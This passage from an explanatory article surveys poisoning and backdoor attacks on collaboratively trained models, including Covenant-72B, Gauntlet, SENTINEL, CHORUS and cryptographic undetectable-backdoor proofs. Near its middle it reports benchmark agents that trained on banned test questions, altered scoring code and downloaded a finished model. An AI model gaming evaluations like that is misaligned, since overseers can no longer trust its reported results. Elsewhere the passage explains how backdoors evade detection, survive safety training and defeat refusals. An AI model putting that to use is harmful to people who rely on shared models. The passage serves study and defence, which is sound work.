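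**Trusted reference data.** FLTrust, a 2021 method that Liu and colleagues describe, relies on checked data at the server, as Xiao and colleagues' method does. It can tolerate a majority of bad contributors, but the result depends heavily on the reference data. If the data come from hospitals like the five that reported 0, the two dissenters will look wrong even if they are honest.

BOBA, a method Erbani and colleagues describe, also uses reference data but is more tolerant of unusual participants. It estimates what mix of categories would produce each update and rejects the update if that mix makes no sense. In the scan example, an honest update must lie between −1 and +1. An update of 0.9 could come from a hospital where 95% of scans are benign, but an update of 3 would require 200% benign scans and −100% malignant ones. An attacker can still send any update that corresponds to a plausible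 mix.

The two dissenting hospitals could also train their own model and get their 10, without anyone deciding whether they are honest. But if they mix in other participants' models, they again have to tell honest participants from saboteurs, because a saboteur can imitate a hospital with similar patients.

### The case against large models

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that the same problem affects models trained on text from the public, where every writer is in effect a participant. Their argument has four steps:

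1. The best models need more text than anyone can check. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. A billion people who each write a page a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, roughly a hundred times as many as all books contain.
2. These models work best with very many parameters, and when they memorise much of their training data.
3. Honest writers differ widely. They would complete "the greatest tennis player is" with different names, and more text from each of them would not bring them into agreement.
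4. Each training step estimates an average gradient. Secure training is therefore unlikely to be easier than estimating an average when some of the reports are false, and the known limits on that task get worse with more parameters and more disagreement.

They conclude that a model cannot be both highly accurate and strongly protected against poisoning, and they make a similar argument about privacy. They call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

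Honest gradients also differ by chance, and these differences grow with the number of parameters. If a user has *m* examples and the model has *d* parameters, the user's average gradient typically misses its true value by σ√(*d*/*m*), where σ is the noise in one parameter from one example. With 175 billion parameters and a million examples per user, this is about 418σ. An attacker can therefore change a gradient a lot without making it stand out from the honest ones.

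Several objections weaken the word "impossible". The fourth step compares two problems, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that secure training is unlikely to be the easier one. A large error across billions of parameters need not change what a model does, since many different parameter settings can produce nearly the same answers. The theorems that El-Mhamdi and colleagues rely on also describe the worst case, so they rule out a general guarantee of safety but don't show that every model is unsafe.

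Developers can also use information that the server in the theorems lacks. They know where much of their text came from and can give more weight to sources they trust. If each owner's data trains a separate expert, as in FlexOlmo, developers can remove one owner's contribution later. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that verified text is too scarce to train the most accurate models, and that fine-tuning, fixed rules and standing instructions fall far short of a security guarantee. The scarcity argument is weaker for a model that learns general language from the public and sensitive skills from a smaller, checked source than for one trained from scratch.

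The unavoidable error also shrinks with the share of bad participants. In the earlier example with *B*² = 2, it is 0.02 when 10% are bad, but only about 0.0001 when 0.1% are. These figures assume the same *G*², which could be enormous for a large model. Bad participants who are a small share of the whole pool can also supply a large share of the data on one subject. If only five people have written about a rare drug and three of their accounts are false, most of what a model can learn about it is false.

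## Can a pool judge contributions by their effect on test results?

A server that has test data can check an update directly, without comparing it to anyone else's. It applies the update to a copy of the model, measures the loss before and after, and accepts the update if the loss falls. If θ is the current model, *u* is the update and β sets the size of the trial step, the update's score is

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta + \beta u)$$

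Suppose the hospitals' one-parameter model is at *w* = 1, β is 1, and the server tests four of the earlier updates on a single case with a 2 cm tumour. The scores depend on where that case comes from:

| Update | Score if the test operation took 5 hours | Score if it took half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, +0.8 | 7.0 | −7.4 |
| Hospital B, +0.4 | 4.2 | −3.0 |
| Hospital C, +11.6 (the typing error) | −399 | −608 |
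| The clinic with the quick technique, −0.3 | −4.0 | 1.4 |

With the 5-hour case, the server accepts A and B and rejects the typing error. It would do the same even if nine tenths of the pool sent bad updates, a share that no median or trimmed mean could withstand. But it also rejects the clinic's honest update. With a test case from the clinic, it accepts the clinic's update and rejects A and B. As with FLTrust's reference data, the result depends on who chooses the test cases.

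### A language model trained by strangers

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest trial of this approach. Participants used ordinary internet connections to train a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without approval. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency for contributing machine-learning models and evaluating other people's (*Bittensor Protocol*, 2025).

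An uncompressed update to a model this size would take up about 290 gigabytes. The participants used a method called SparseLoCo to shrink it to about 2. Each round works like this:

1. Every participant starts from the same model and takes 30 training steps on its own share of the text. The total change is its update, *u*.
2. It adds 95% of *e*, the part of its earlier updates that it has not yet sent.
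3. In each block of 4,096 values, it keeps the 64 largest, rounds each to 2 bits and uploads them. The rest becomes the new *e*.
4. Everyone downloads the accepted updates and adds their average to the model, so all participants hold the same model again.

In symbols, where Top-*k* keeps the largest values and *Q* rounds them, a participant sends

$$\hat u = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(u + 0.95\,e)\big), \qquad e_{\text{new}} = u + 0.95\,e - \hat u$$

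Suppose a participant's update has two values, 0.5 and 0.3, but it can send only one. It sends the 0.5 and keeps the 0.3 for later. By the next round, the 0.3 has shrunk to 0.285. If the new update is 0.2 and 0.3, the second value totals 0.585, so the participant sends it. Small changes that repeatedly go in the same direction are therefore sent eventually. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds for everything else.

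### How Gauntlet chooses and pays participants

A validator used a mechanism called Gauntlet to decide which updates to accept. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and some of the details below come from that version.

1. The validator picks a few participants at random and calculates the loss score of each one's update on a small sample of text. For the smaller model, it tested five participants per round.
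2. A participant's score can change a lot between rounds even if its behaviour does not, so the validator uses only the order of the scores. It feeds this into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which keeps a running rating for each participant.
3. The validator runs cheaper checks on many more participants. It checks that each one uploaded an update on time and in the right format, and compares a few of its parameters with the validator's own to see whether it still has the current model. In the 2025 version, each failure cut a participant's standing by a quarter, so five in a row would leave it with 24%.
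4. Each participant has to train on text that the validator assigns to it. The validator compares how much the update helps on that text with how much it helps on random text, and keeps a running average of which is larger:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{score}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

5. It multiplies μ by the rating. The updates of the highest-scoring participants, up to 20 in the Covenant run, go into the average.
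6. Each accepted update is scaled relative to the median length, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending a huge one.
7. Payment depends on the square of how far a participant's score is above the lowest.

The fourth step deals with copying. Participants can see each other's uploads, so one could submit somebody else's update and collect payment for it. But that update came from different text, so it should improve results on the copier's assigned text no more than on any other text, and the copier's μ stays near zero. The same applies to an owner who sends one update from several accounts.

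Squaring the scores also discourages multiple accounts. If each account's margin above the lowest score were proportional to its computing power, an owner with ten processors would earn 100 units from one account, but only 10 in total from ten single-processor accounts.

In simulations with the smaller model, a participant that trained on twice as much text rose in the ratings, and one that fell three rounds behind dropped quickly. These tests cover effort and faults, but not deliberate sabotage. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious participants, and that a single bad update can do harm before the validator lowers its sender's rating, though scaling limits that harm.

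### What the run achieved

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the validator accepted 16.9. At least 70 different identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because identities can change owners. But one owner can hold several identities, so the number of independent owners could be below 70. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so the pool was open mainly to people with expensive equipment.

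The table compares the model, before any training for conversation, with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
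| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Lidin and colleagues describe the results as broadly competitive, but warn that the comparison is not fully controlled because the models differ in their training text, how they split text into tokens, and how long they trained. Covenant's lead on MMLU also depends on a short final training phase with higher-quality text, including instructions, code and maths, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before that phase, Covenant was about 3 points behind both other models.

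The other models are also old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *ImportAI 449* that LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. He calls Covenant a meaningful demonstration but far from the frontier. It used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while the leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He can imagine models trained this way running on people's own devices while the largest proprietary models run in the cloud.

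The results are good evidence that compressed updates from a changing group of participants can train a useful model. They are weaker evidence of security. Lidin and colleagues give low quality and suspected copying as reasons for rejecting updates, but do not report how many participants were trying to do damage. If nobody seriously attacked a run, its benchmark scores would be the same whether or not Gauntlet could stop an attack.

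### What has happened since

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, has since left Bittensor. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's decentralisation "theatre" and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the public was led to believe. Covenant said the network had suspended payments to its projects and taken away its moderation rights. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of the accusations. Dare and Steeves had both helped write the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

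Other groups have continued with smaller models. The Fair Observer opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of processors, from high-end machines to gaming devices. Chutes, a Bittensor project, announced another 8-billion-parameter run in September that it said had cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The release gives no test results for the model.

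Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a much larger open project, which will train a model on 18 trillion tokens until December. The project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, but a foundation donated the computing power. Outsiders can watch the training and learn from it without the project having to accept updates from them.

### Who runs the test

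Everyone in the pool has to trust the validator. Bittensor is designed to combine scores from several validators, who put up tokens they can lose if they behave dishonestly. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, though, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied both the list of accepted participants and the reference copy of the model. If that validator were dishonest, it could favour its own accounts or exclude a rival, and the excluded participant would have trouble proving it. Covenant's dispute with Bittensor was also about who controlled the payments.

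VRAM AI, a company building a similar network, says it reduces the need for trust by running the loss test inside secure hardware that signs each score. It reports a complete trial with a small language model, but this is the company's own account. A signature could show that the hardware ran a particular test, much as a proof of computation could show how a participant made its update, but it can't show that the test was a good one.

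### Whose loss counts

Covenant's participants all trained on the same kinds of text to reduce the same loss. The organisers chose the model and the data, and adjusted the training along the way, for example by applying only 65% of the average update once the loss stopped improving. The participants earned tokens for their work, so they did not need to want the resulting model. Covenant therefore shows that strangers can train towards one agreed loss, at least when they are paid, but it is not evidence that systems with different objectives can share a model.

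Even with an agreed loss, the average over all the test text can hide a large change on a small part of it. Suppose 1% of the test text is about medicine. One update lowers the loss on medical text by 0.5 but raises it by 0.01 on everything else. Its score, the drop in average loss, is 0.005 − 0.0099 = −0.0049, so it fails. An update with the opposite effects scores +0.0049 and passes, although it makes the model much worse at medicine.

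Each hospital could instead accept only the updates that help on its own cases. That amounts to building a personal model, and the hospital needs enough local cases for a useful test.

### Training for the score

Participants who earn money from a score may improve the score rather than the model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an earlier Bittensor project that rewarded only the best model. This encouraged participants to hoard their models, although sharing them might have helped the project more.

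Gauntlet pays for improvement within one round, which may not be what most improves the final model. In the run with 1.2 billion parameters, the loss at first fell faster than in a conventional run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants had either used more data or adjusted their settings to lower the loss immediately. Taking smaller steps, for instance, can lower the loss immediately but slow later learning. The early lead did not last, as the finished model scored within half a point of the conventional one on three benchmarks. This fits the explanation that participants adjusted their settings, but doesn't prove it.

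AI agents can also look for ways to cheat on a test. Clark describes PostTrainBench, in which agents had ten hours to improve small language models on set benchmarks. The rules banned training on the test questions, but some agents did it anyway. One altered the scoring code to inflate its results, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it had been given. The more capable agents seemed better at finding such shortcuts. These agents all worked alone, but a pool that rewards agents by test score would give them a similar incentive. Gauntlet draws its test text at random from a very large collection, which is harder to prepare for than a small, fixed set of hospital cases would be.

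### What a small sample misses

A validator has to test updates quickly, so it uses little text. Suppose an update causes the model to give dangerous advice in a kind of conversation that accounts for one in 10,000 texts. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing no such conversation. Even if the sample contains one, that text counts for only a thousandth of the average loss, and a small improvement elsewhere could outweigh it.

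More samples help with behaviour that is merely rare, but not with a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary text.

### When each participant holds part of the model

Gauntlet needs participants who can hold the entire model. People with smaller machines can split it up, so that one group, called a stage, holds the first few layers, the next stage holds the layers after those, and so on. Text enters at the first stage, and every participant passes its results, called activations, to someone in the next stage. Gradients then travel back through the stages.

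This makes it harder to find the source of an error. If someone in stage 3 sends bad activations, an honest participant in stage 4 will calculate a bad result from them. A validator that tested only the resulting updates could blame the wrong participant.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places a trusted verifier between every two stages. The verifier keeps a momentum-style running average (β = 0.9) of the activations that each stage's participants send. It measures how far each participant's activations are from that average in four ways, and does the same for gradients. It sets limits on these distances based on the spread of earlier honest values. It bans a participant that exceeds a limit five times, but 100 clean steps cancel one violation. If a verifier catches a participant in stage 3, for example, it signals the verifiers further along not to penalize the participants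 there.

The table shows results when attackers used a mixture of methods. In the first three rows, the model had 0.6 billion parameters and three of the eight participants at each stage were malicious. Precision is the share of banned participants that were malicious, recall is the share of malicious participants that the verifiers caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Model and training text | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss under attack | Final loss with no attack |
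|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| 0.6B, FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| 0.6B, OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| 4B, FineWeb, 176 participants (activation attacks only) | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

SENTINEL protected the models well in these tests, even though it missed nearly a third of the attackers in the largest one. But it failed to detect any of the attackers in four kinds of gradient attack on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the final loss was between 3.89 and 3.99 instead of 3.82. At a loss of 3.99, the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability than at 3.82, though Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the effect of undetected attacks limited. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of the eight bans were against honest participants.

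The method needs trusted verifiers, honest participants at the first and last stages, and an initial period with no attacks. It does not cover backdoors. It also needs an honest majority at every stage, which is harder to get than an honest majority overall. If 32 of 128 participants are malicious and the pool assigns everyone at random to 16 stages of eight, the chance that at least one stage has four or more malicious members is over 80%. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of attackers at each stage. Random assignment is safer when stages are larger. By a formula that Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, 16 stages of 100 participants will all have an honest majority, with 95% probability, as long as no more than 528 of the 1,600 participants are malicious.

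## Can one participant hide a behaviour in the shared model?

A backdoor passes tests on ordinary cases because it does nothing there. Suppose the hospitals' model has a second input, *t*, which is 1 if the scan carries a certain small mark and 0 if it doesn't, and a second parameter, *v*:

$$\text{hours} = wx + vt$$

If *w* is 3 and *v* is −5, the model predicts 6 hours for a 2 cm tumour, but 1 hour if the scan carries the mark. Ordinary scans don't carry it, so a validator gets the same loss with *v* at −5 as with *v* at 0. Hospitals that test both models on their own patients and vote have no reason to prefer either.

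Honest training doesn't remove the backdoor either. The slope of the squared error with respect to *v* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2t\,(wx + vt - y)$$

which is zero on every unmarked scan, so honest hospitals leave *v* as they find it. Suppose *v* starts at 0, and one hospital out of four sends −5 in every round. The average is −1.25 after one round and −2.19 after two, and it approaches −5. If the four hospitals instead merge finished models once, *v* stays at −1.25 and the prediction for a marked scan is 4.75 hours. A single merge dilutes a backdoor, while repeated averaging can bring it to full strength.

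The median would stop this attack, because the three honest hospitals all send the same *v*. But real networks have no parameter reserved for a mark. Each parameter helps process many kinds of input, and honest updates to it differ, so an attacker can build a backdoor from small changes to many parameters, each within the range of honest updates. Robust rules guarantee only that the result is close to the honest mean, and a model close to that mean can still contain a backdoor.

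### One bad model in a merge

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that earlier backdoors that worked well in a single image classifier succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging, because merging scales down each model's contribution. They then designed an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker contributed only one model. The defences available at the time all failed to stop it. The attack could also affect tasks that other people had contributed. In one example, the attacker supplies a model that recognises everyday objects and animals, and the merged model then misreads a speed limit sign as a stop sign when the attacker's trigger is on it.

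In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones. With the best merging method they tried, the trigger still worked more than 70% of the time on the backdoored models' tasks and more than 35% of the time across all six tasks. It also became more effective on a task whose own model was clean. Their defence finds the parameters that react most to small disturbances in the input and resets them to the original model's values. This lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and reduced accuracy by about 1%, so a trigger that worked most of the time would usually still work.

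### A participant with one stage of the model

When participants split a model into stages, one who controls only a middle stage can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is possible even though that participant sees neither the input text nor the model's answers. In the experiment, a language model with 1 billion parameters was divided into four stages and fine-tuned on conversations about finance, while an attacker controlled the second stage. The loss on the finance task hardly changed, but when a dangerous request included the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%.

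The researchers then trained the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The trigger still worked on more than 60% of these requests, although the same safety training erased a cruder version of the backdoor. The experiment used one small model, and the attacker knew which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work, and SENTINEL does not cover backdoors.

### A fixed number of documents

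An attacker can also plant a backdoor through training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the text, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

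If each document has 1,000 tokens, 250 documents make up 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage of each set, the attacker would have needed about 10,800 documents for the largest. Random checks also become less useful as the set grows. Someone who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has a 34% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in the smallest set but only a 1% chance in the largest, and would still have to recognise it.

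Many defences in federated learning assume that a small enough fraction of malicious participants does little harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues' cost argument also relies on fractions, since an attacker who needs 25% of all phones must buy more of them as the pool grows. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger pool costs no more to attack and has more contributors who might try.

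Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. But they put all the documents into one training set, and an attacker in a pool that averages and filters updates might need more than 250 documents, or might have to keep contributing them. Their largest model is also less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B, so the number of documents needed could change in larger models.

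### Backdoors as directions

A merged model's owner can try to subtract a backdoor in the same way that Ilharco and colleagues subtracted toxicity. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector as the difference between two models fine-tuned for the same task, one with the backdoor and one without:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

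In the hospital model, the backdoored parameters are (3, −5) and the clean ones are (3, 0), so the vector from clean to backdoored is (0, −5). Adding it to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from the backdoored model removes it.

A defender doesn't have the attacker's vector, but may be able to use a substitute. Pawlak and colleagues trained their own backdoor, with a white square as the trigger, and subtracted its vector from the merged model. This helps if the vectors of different backdoors point in similar directions. On one set of images, the vectors of BadMerging attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.54 for ordinary task vectors. On another set, the gap was small (0.60 against 0.56).

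Their explanation is that these attacks exploit weaknesses already in the original model. The triggers kept working even when every merged model was clean, so inspecting the contributors would not have removed those weaknesses. Every participant needs a copy of the original model to merge their work, and any of them can search that copy for weaknesses.

The researchers merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones. The last two columns show how often the trigger worked after they subtracted the vector for one of two substitute backdoors.

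| Attack and images | No defence | White square subtracted | Another simple backdoor subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
| Pawlak and colleagues' own attack, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Pawlak and colleagues' own attack, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 89.2% |

Subtraction needs little computation and no knowledge of the trigger, and it lowered accuracy by less than half a point. But it is a weak defence, especially against the stronger attack. The tests covered only image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues note that nobody has established whether the approach works for large language models.

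### Neighbours who test one another's adapters

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes CHORUS, a much more effective defence against one kind of backdoor, which makes the model refuse any request that contains a trigger word. This backdoor is hard to spot because safe models also refuse some requests. CHORUS is for groups that fine-tune a language model without a server, with each participant averaging its adapter with those of its neighbours.

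The researchers connected 16 participants so that each had three neighbours, and made one participant an attacker. The attacker's neighbours looked normal for about ten rounds. After all 24 rounds, the trigger made the neighbours' models refuse 48% to 63% of requests on average, depending on the model and data, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. They also passed the backdoor on to their own neighbours.

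With CHORUS, each participant screens every adapter before averaging it:

1. The receiver picks a word of its own and writes prompts that contain an example in which someone refuses a request containing that word. It then makes another request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger.
2. If the adapter refuses more than 25% of 30 such prompts, the receiver flags it. Everyone who received the same adapter shares their scores, and they reject it if a majority flagged it.
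3. In a second test, the receiver gives the adapter prompts with a helpful example instead, and collects phrases that keep recurring in its answers. A backdoored adapter often produces its memorised refusal here. The receivers pool these phrases.
4. For each phrase *y*, the receiver measures Δ(*y*), the average rise in the phrase's log-probability per token when the prompt shows it. A model that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to produce it, while one that has memorised it hardly changes. The receiver compares the sender's adapter with its own:

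$$r(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sender}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{receiver}}(y)}$$

5. It rejects the adapter if *r* is below 0.1 for any phrase, after setting aside stock phrases that its own adapter also knows. Participants stop using a neighbour that keeps failing either test, but check it again every ten rounds.

In one case, seeing the attacker's refusal raised the refusal's log-probability by 1.07 in the receivers' adapters and lowered it by 0.08 in the attacker's, so *r* was about −0.07. Across all the phrases tested in runs with one to three attackers, *r* was at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest participants.

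The table compares CHORUS with AlignIns, an earlier method that rejects adapters whose parameters differ most from the others'. The first three columns of figures show how often the trigger worked on the attacker's neighbours.

| Model and data | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Honest adapters AlignIns rejected | Honest adapters CHORUS rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37% | 0.1% |
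| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 36% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected all of the attacker's adapters, and the shared model then produced about as many refusals as a clean model. AlignIns often blocked the backdoor too, but it discarded over a third of the honest participants' adapters, because unusual training data produces unusual parameters. CHORUS largely avoids this by testing what an adapter does.

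Neither of its tests was enough alone. In the first setting in the table, each missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters. The first test works immediately but weakens as the attacker's model memorises its refusal, while the second needs a few rounds to collect phrases. In a single run, Biswas and colleagues let the attacker train against the first test. The attacker's neighbours still excluded it in round 5. When they checked it again in round 15, all three scored it below 25% on the first test, which alone would have let it back in, but the second test rejected it. Biswas and colleagues did not try an attacker that trained against both tests.

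CHORUS assumes that most of every participant's neighbours are honest. Each participant has three neighbours, so the assumption fails if two of them are dishonest. If a second attacker joined the 16-participant network at a random position, it would have a 4 in 15 chance of sharing a neighbour with the first and breaking the assumption. One owner with several identities could break it deliberately. Screening also makes each run take three to four times as long.

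Both tests check for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that gave bad medical advice. They might also reject an honest company's adapter if the company had trained it to decline certain requests with a standard sentence, since it too would have memorised a refusal.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

CHORUS works because the backdoor leaves traces in the model's behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors leave no traces a defender could feasibly find. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell customers a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves the loan.

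The first proof shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any model from defenders who can query the model but can't see its parameters. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ would be as hard as forging a signature. Someone who sees several inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't make a new one. Members of a pool usually have the parameters, so this proof matters more to those who only receive the model's answers.

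The second proof covers defenders who see all the parameters and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the model correctly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, assuming certain well-studied mathematical problems have no fast solution.

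Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. But for defenders who can see the parameters, they proved this for only two kinds of model, neither of which resembles a modern language model. They also show that further training may not remove a backdoor, because an attacker can make the signature-based backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that withstands it.

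### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that when the correct answers have a suitable structure, a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Their methods only ask the model questions, so the defender doesn't need its parameters. They build on the idea of working out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random ones.

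For example, suppose operations take 3 hours per centimetre, and a backdoored model predicts this correctly except when the width contains a secret pattern of digits, as in 2.0417 cm, where it predicts 1 hour. To get a prediction for 2.0417 cm, the defender picks a random width, say 1.3 cm, and asks the model about the sum, 3.3417 cm, and about 1.3 cm. The model answers 10.0251 and 3.9 hours, and subtracting gives 6.1251 hours, the right answer for 2.0417 cm. Neither question is likely to contain the secret pattern, and the defender never learns whether there was one.

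This works because the true durations lie on a straight line. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so an attacker can't weaken it by building a cleverer one. But the defender has to know that the true answers have such a structure, and nobody has a comparable rule for reading scans or answering open questions.

### What poisoned labels can and cannot hide

Attackers who plant a backdoor through training data have less freedom than Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker, who can change the model or its random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what they can hide. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If an attacker could install a rule that nobody else could learn from examples, defenders could only block triggers one at a time, and the attacker could always make new ones. The proof that this cannot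 happen is short:

1. The attacker labels a sample of inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model on them. The secret rule affects training only through these labels.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model responds to new triggers and ignores nearly everything else.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples.
4. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers too.

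In symbols, if *S* is the defender's sample and *B* reports whether the backdoor fires on input *x*, the reconstructed rule is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

Its error rate is at most the larger of the two rates at which the attacker's own method misses triggers and fires on other inputs. So an attacker cannot use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help, because a defender with full access can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the parameters, it got there through the labels.

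Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. This table shows how often each side classified new inputs correctly after training on 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

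| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models still recognised 82% to 87% of their own training examples under the hard rule, so they had memorised triggers without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers. In three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word choice as the trigger, the attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

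Kaneko states that the theorem covers only reconstruction of the rule. It doesn't show how to tell whether a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. The defender needs full access to the model and must already have representative examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. An existing search method could supply these examples for simple rules. When a trigger consisted of ten separate strings that all had to appear, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule from 10,000 examples found by this method.

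The theorem is also consistent with the 2022 proofs, because it doesn't cover attackers who write the parameters directly, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

In a pool, the limit applies to people who contribute only labelled data. It can also apply to a participant who trains a backdoored model locally, if the secret rule enters only through labels. But a participant who sends an update or a finished model can also write the parameters directly, and the recipient can't tell from the parameters alone whether they did.

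## Can a participant prove how its update was made?

Since the parameters can't show how a participant produced them, a pool could ask for a proof. Such a proof might support any of four claims:

1. The participant ran the computation it says it ran.
2. It ran that computation on data it had committed to.
3. Those data were sound.
4. The resulting model is safe.

Hospital C carried out the agreed training step on the record it had, but its clerk had typed 60 hours instead of 6. The hospital could prove the first two claims, but its update would still make the shared model worse. Sound data don't guarantee a safe result either, since the number sequences that passed on a teacher model's tendency to cheat at chess contained nothing a reader could object to.

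A participant commits to data by publishing a short code, called a commitment, calculated from the data. It can keep the data secret, but if it later swaps in other data, the code won't match.

### Logging the training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a log that somebody else can check:

1. The participant saves the model's parameters every *k* steps. It also records its settings, which examples it used in each step, and a code calculated from those examples.
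2. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp.
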